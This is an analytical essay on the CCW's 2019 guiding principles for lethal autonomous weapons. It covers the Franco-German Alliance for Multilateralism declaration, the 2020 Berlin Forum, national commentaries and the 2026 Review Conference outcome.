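The GGE's 2018 report describes an anti-tank artillery munition that shows how much the principles leave open. The crew chooses a target area and fires, and the warhead releases two smaller munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that scan an area 200 metres across. Each munition fires a metal slug at a target if it detects one and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can control or stop the munitions after their release. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years, and two states had approved it in legal reviews.

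Under (a), a commander who uses this munition must comply with IHL, which means distinguishing military targets from civilian ones, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking precautions before the attack. All of this was already the law. The principle doesn't specify how certain the commander must be that a hot metal object in the area will be a tank and not a lorry, or whether a person must identify the target. States that considered existing law sufficient could therefore accept (a) as easily as states that wanted a treaty. Moyes also criticises (a) for omitting human rights law, which matters when police or soldiers use force outside armed conflict. An anti-tank round would seldom raise that problem, but other autonomous weapons could.

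Principle (c) goes further by making human-machine interaction a means of ensuring that the commander complies with the law. For this munition, the interaction takes place during design and testing, and again when the crew selects the area. Firing at an armoured column in an empty desert calls for less checking than firing near a road that civilians use. Principle (c) reflects that difference by requiring attention to the operational context, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Moyes notes that "operational context" could mean the circumstances of one attack or something as broad as use at sea. On the broad reading, a general approval for use on land might satisfy the principle.

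The principle also leaves open whether someone must be able to intervene after launch. In 2019 several delegations thought human control depended on this ability, while others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can stop it. The United States (2018) argued in a working paper that states could use simple automation appropriately by other means, such as programming a system to operate only within set geographic boundaries. Since (c) allows interaction in "various forms" and at "various stages", a state could defend the munition on similar grounds.

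Adding the Franco-German phrase to (c) might not have changed this. France and Germany's standard of "sufficient" control depended on what operators knew, so a well-informed artillery crew could meet it. The treaty that Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed would have been a greater obstacle, because it extended human control to the selection of targets, and this munition's sensors make the final selection.

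If the munition hit a bus, principles (b) and (d) would keep accountability with people. Neither principle addresses Moyes's concern that a commander might be formally accountable for an attack without being reasonably responsible for its outcome, because the armed forces had authorised a weapon with too much autonomy.

Under principle (h), states should consider how such technology might help them uphold the law. The delegation that presented the munition argued along these lines that the weapon's precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. A government could cite (h) in support of such an argument, but the principle doesn't require it to produce evidence, compare the munition with a particular alternative or act on what it finds. Moyes accepts that new technology can reduce the risk to civilians compared with older weapons. He objects to presenting this as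 better compliance with the law, because a commander who cannot attack lawfully with the weapons available can always decide not to attack.

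## The endorsement in New York and what followed in Geneva

On 26 September 2019, France and Germany presented the eleven guiding principles in New York at a meeting of the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of states they had started that year to support cooperation through international institutions. Foreign ministers were already in the city for the opening of the UN General Assembly. The GGE had affirmed the principles five weeks earlier, and the CCW states would adopt them in November.

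The ministers all aimed to promote a "rules-based international order", according to Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots:’ Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* (2019). They took up six issues, including climate change, girls' education and autonomous weapons. The German Federal Foreign Office credits Maas with putting autonomous weapons on the agenda. Human Rights Watch noted that no such high-level group had acknowledged the problem before.

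A declaration in the Alliance needed only willing signatories, so no single government could block it, as Russia or the United States could in the CCW. But it committed only the governments that signed it, and it had no official standing in the GGE.

### The text of the declaration

The declaration has four short paragraphs, with the principles attached. In the first, the Alliance for Multilateralism called on states to sustain arms control in general. In the second, it said that the production, use and transfer of "future weapons systems containing autonomous functions" should be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". It used the third to ask states to help the GGE clarify and develop "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework", and the last to encourage them to promote the "worldwide application" of the principles and work on expanding them.

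A government could satisfy the phrase "State-control" by keeping a fully autonomous weapon securely in its own arsenal, so the phrase does not guarantee human control. The attached principles do require human responsibility and a human chain of command, but France and Germany did not restore what the GGE had left out. The declaration contains no commitment to "sufficient human control", no code of conduct and no committee of experts, all of which they had proposed in 2017 and 2018. The consensus rule did not apply in New York, so they could not blame it for these omissions. They may have worried that a stronger text would reopen the argument in Geneva before the November vote.

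Human Rights Watch called the declaration unambitious because it fell far short of a ban treaty, and ambiguous because it endorsed the GGE's undefined "normative framework". Mary Wareham still described the declaration as a step towards a treaty she considered inevitable.

### How many states endorsed it

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) reported that at least 16 foreign ministers accepted an invitation from Maas and his French colleague, Jean-Yves Le Drian, to co-sign the text. Human Rights Watch wrote that ministers from France, Germany and "dozens of other countries" had endorsed it. The German ministry reported that more than 50 foreign ministers attended the meeting. The Friedrich Ebert Stiftung's *Moving Beyond the 11 Guiding Principles to a Multilateral Instrument* (2020) referred to "some 40" Alliance members championing the principles.

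These figures measure different things. The German figure is for attendance, and the ministry said that "ministers signed" but not how many. The figure of 40 is for support for the principles in 2020, which a government could give without having signed anything in New York. Only the campaign counted signatures, and its figure is a minimum that appears to leave out Maas and Le Drian. "Dozens" may also be correct, but Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch, coordinated the campaign, and the campaign used the more cautious number in its later account.

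None of these sources lists the signatories, so the best-supported answer is that at least 16 ministers co-signed at the invitation of France and Germany. The total was probably no higher than the attendance, which was just over 50.

### The resemblance to the Berlin declaration

The New York text closely resembles the declaration on arms control that Maas issued with his Swedish and Dutch colleagues at the Berlin conference in March 2019. Both refer to "the crucial role of arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation" in nearly the same sentence. Diplomats use each of these terms constantly, but two nearly identical sentences within about six months suggest shared drafting. German officials most likely reused their own wording, since Germany was behind both texts and France had not signed the first.

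A German statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 10 October also fits this explanation. As quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Germany warned that "future weapons systems featuring autonomous functions" could help erode arms control, which is almost the Alliance's phrase. It then said Maas had started a dialogue "aimed at capturing new technologies and rethinking arms control", which adapts the title of the Berlin series.

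The shared sentence is the clearest textual trace of the first Berlin conference in a document about autonomous weapons, but it concerns arms control as a whole. The parts of the New York declaration that deal with autonomous weapons rely on the GGE's principles and its plan for a framework, so their wording came from Geneva.

### Old text under a new title

In November 2019, Article 36 criticised how France and Germany had used the Alliance. It argued that presenting the principles as a political declaration allowed the two governments to claim they had kept their promise to work for one, although "the content of the text remains the same".

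The charge is largely right about the content. The attached principles match those the CCW states adopted, apart from a few words missing from (c) that barely affect its meaning. The main addition is the call for "worldwide application". According to their introduction, the principles are guidance for the GGE. The Alliance wanted governments to apply them, though states that signed agreed only to encourage this.

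There is less evidence that France and Germany made the claim. Article 36 wrote only that the new title "enables" them to make it. The German ministry's statement of 15 November described the New York text more modestly, as a joint declaration "in support of" the principles and further talks. It mentioned the Franco-German draft of 2018 separately and did not present the New York text as fulfilling that draft.

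Germany believed that the endorsement had built support for the adoption in Geneva. Maas thanked the countries that had joined "our appeal" in New York, and his ministry listed the meeting among his personal efforts to advance the negotiations. Germany's view is plausible, because it is harder for diplomats to reopen a text that their minister has publicly endorsed. The declaration may also have influenced what governments said. On 17 October, Bulgaria told the disarmament committee that it wanted a framework on the "production, use, and transfer" of autonomous weapons, the same words in the same order as in the Alliance's text.

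But the GGE had already affirmed all eleven principles by consensus in August, with Russia and the United States present. The best evidence for Germany's view would be a government that doubted the principles in September but no longer did after New York. Neither the ministry nor the campaigners name such a government. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought the approach wasted time, and in October it told the General Assembly that vague frameworks and extra principles were "a form of diplomatic treading water".

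### The Berlin Forum of April 2020

Germany used the Alliance again the following spring, when it held the Berlin Forum online on 1 and 2 April 2020 to support that year's GGE. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Forum on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), the aim was to make the principles more concrete and help the talks towards a framework. The ministry counted 63 participating countries. Geyer and Acheson (2020), in *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany’s online forum*, report more than 300 registered participants from 70 countries, some of whom may not have attended.

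Maas and Nakamitsu, who had both spoken in Berlin a year earlier, gave the opening statements, and Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross again took part. Maas called letting machines make life-and-death decisions "a red line we should never cross". Brazil had also organised an event to prepare for the GGE, a symposium in February.

At the opening, the GGE's new chair, Ambassador Janis Karklins of Latvia, said he had asked the CCW states for national commentaries on how they put the principles into practice. He hoped that similarities between the commentaries would lead to an international framework, and he wanted to start drafting an outcome document in 2020 for adoption in 2021. Speaking personally, he suggested that the GGE concentrate on keeping humans in control of lethal force and leave technical discussions of weapons aside.

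The first session dealt with the human role in the use of force. Karl Chang of the US Department of Defense opposed any new standard of human control. He argued that new principles should not stigmatise technology that might protect civilians, and that the GGE should discuss what IHL requires in particular military situations. Lawand agreed that existing law already limits autonomy. She thought a weapon that is unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space would be unlawful. But she also thought the law left some questions open and that states needed to agree on further limits. She proposed restricting a weapon's targets and tasks, restricting where and for how long it operates, and requiring that people be able to supervise it and intervene.

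These limits would make principle (c) much easier to apply. A commander could check whether a weapon had a defined target type, a boundary and a time limit, whereas "human-machine interaction" alone provides no such test. An Airbus manager described the manufacturer's difficulty. The company wanted its future combat air system, planned for around 2040, to be both technologically superior and fully under human control.

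The main dispute at the forum came in the second session, over whether governments should apply the principles nationally. Pamela Moraga of Chile argued that they should not. She said the principles were meant to guide the GGE, and that applying them nationally would in effect make them binding. They would then become an end in themselves instead of a starting point. She also feared that the debate would shift in favour of states developing autonomous weapons over those that wanted to prohibit them.

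Moraga's last concern is understandable, because a government with a weapons programme can describe its reviews, tests and command procedures, while one without such weapons has little national practice to report. Comparing national practice could make the military powers' existing procedures look like the international standard. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, speaking in a personal capacity, had already praised the US directive on autonomy in weapons as "top level design criteria" and recommended that governments exchange such documents. The German ministry's article on the forum described the principles as "binding" without qualification, the status that Moraga did not want them to acquire.

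Mikaël Griffon of the French foreign ministry was more favourable to applying the principles nationally. He wanted the GGE to examine principle (c) more closely, but thought states could put others into practice by sharing their experience, for example of legal reviews of weapons. France's key requirement was that a decision to use force could always be traced back to human intent. This is a looser test than human approval of each target, because a person could intend an attack in general terms and let a machine choose what to hit.

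Chile and France did agree that (c) mattered most, as did the speakers from Belgium and Brazil. Alessandro Candeas of Brazil wanted a binding protocol but accepted that political declarations might be useful intermediate steps. Belgium's Murielle Marchand warned against adding principles "for the sake of it", and Griffon did not want to expand them much either. The Alliance's call for "expansion" therefore had little support, even from France, which had helped launch the Alliance.

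The third session covered the undefined "framework". Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School presented elements of a treaty requiring "meaningful human control". It would require operators to understand the weapon and its surroundings, require the technology to be predictable and allow intervention, and limit where and when the weapon could operate and what it could target. Amanda Wall of the US State Department replied that states had to agree on substance before choosing a legal form. Lt. Col. David Walker of the British defence ministry objected that a treaty would apply "prohibitions to a concept", since autonomous weapons, unlike landmines, had no established pattern of harm. Geyer and Acheson, whose organisation campaigns for a ban, answered that companies and armed forces were already developing such weapons and that states should act before the harm occurred.

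Anja Dahlmann, who coordinated an international panel of researchers on the subject, raised a practical problem for any treaty. Inspectors might verify that a weapon allowed human control, but its owner could change the software afterwards.

### The German paper and the national commentaries

Germany sent the results to Geneva in a working paper named after the forum, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.2, dated 25 June 2020. According to Geyer and Acheson, Germany had planned to compile the forum's key points in a chair's summary, and the paper probably resulted from that plan. The paper is firm evidence that a German-hosted meeting supplied material to the GGE, but it does not show that a "Capturing Technology" conference did.

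The paper's influence is much harder to show. The chair issued a paper on what the national commentaries had in common, and later a summary of the year's discussions. The GGE had already debated many of the forum's themes for years, and several of the forum's speakers represented governments that could raise the same points in Geneva. A similarity between the German paper and the chair's papers would therefore be weak evidence of influence unless the wording was distinctive.

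Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists national commentaries from 24 states, including China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. States with no known autonomous weapons programme, such as Costa Rica and Mauritius, also contributed, which partly answers Moraga's worry about whose views would count.

Germany submitted its own commentary and a joint one with Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. Chile took part in the exercise despite its objections. France submitted a separate commentary and did not join the group. Germany was still France's partner in the Alliance, but in Geneva it was also working with Brazil and Chile, two of the three states that had proposed in 2018 to negotiate a treaty.

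German officials heard similar arguments in September 2020 at the discussion that the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung summarised. Niels Annen, a minister of state at the German foreign ministry, and Moraga both took part. All the participants agreed that the principles could not be an end in themselves, and a large majority thought that interpreting (b), (c) and (d) in good faith required progress towards a binding instrument. The summary does not identify who held which view, so it does not show whether Germany belonged to the majority.

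### From principles to a two-tier approach

On the day of the adoption in 2019, the German ministry predicted that the CCW states would have a framework ready by their 2021 Review Conference. It expected a final list of principles, and operational guidelines on legal, military and technological questions. France and Germany submitted an outline for a framework in 2021, but the GGE failed to agree on substantive recommendations that year, and the Review Conference in December did little more than continue the talks.

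In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions so that they could be used lawfully. Unlike the guiding principles, the proposal included a category of weapon that states would give up, so it came closer to the "red lines" Maas had announced in 2019. But the category was narrow and close to France's own definition of LAWS, so the prohibition would have required little of France. The second tier was more demanding, because the degree of human control would determine which weapons armies could use.

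The two-tier approach concerned the content of the rules. States could put it into a treaty or a political declaration, so the old disagreement over legal form remained.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

That disagreement was still unresolved when the GGE sent its report to the next Review Conference in September 2026. Rohrbach (2026) explained in *Maschine am Abzug* that the report contained elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Rohrbach, who favours a ban, wrote that American and Russian delegates had attacked wording that had seemed settled for years. The final text omitted an explicit reference to human rights and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. It also omitted a reference to ethical standards, even though the introduction to the 2019 guiding principles, a non-binding text agreed by consensus, had named "relevant ethical perspectives"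 as a guide for the GGE's work.

Rohrbach reported that the Peruvian chair of the responsible committee had suggested drafting a new CCW protocol by 2028. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States instead proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia's objections forced the conference to cancel some of its formal meetings, and delegates continued informally.

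The agreement came after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The GGE has until 2028 to report back on the instrument, whose legal form remains open. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reposted. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. One diplomat from a country that supported new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

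France and Germany no longer had quite the same position. According to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. France had moved some way since 2018, when its diplomats called a treaty neither realistic nor desirable. Germany had stayed closer to its 2018 proposal for an "Outcome Document", which also left the legal status unspecified. The conference's final wording resembles the German position, but the GGE's September report already used "instrument", and Russia's refusal to accept "negotiate" explains the compromise at least as well as German influence does.
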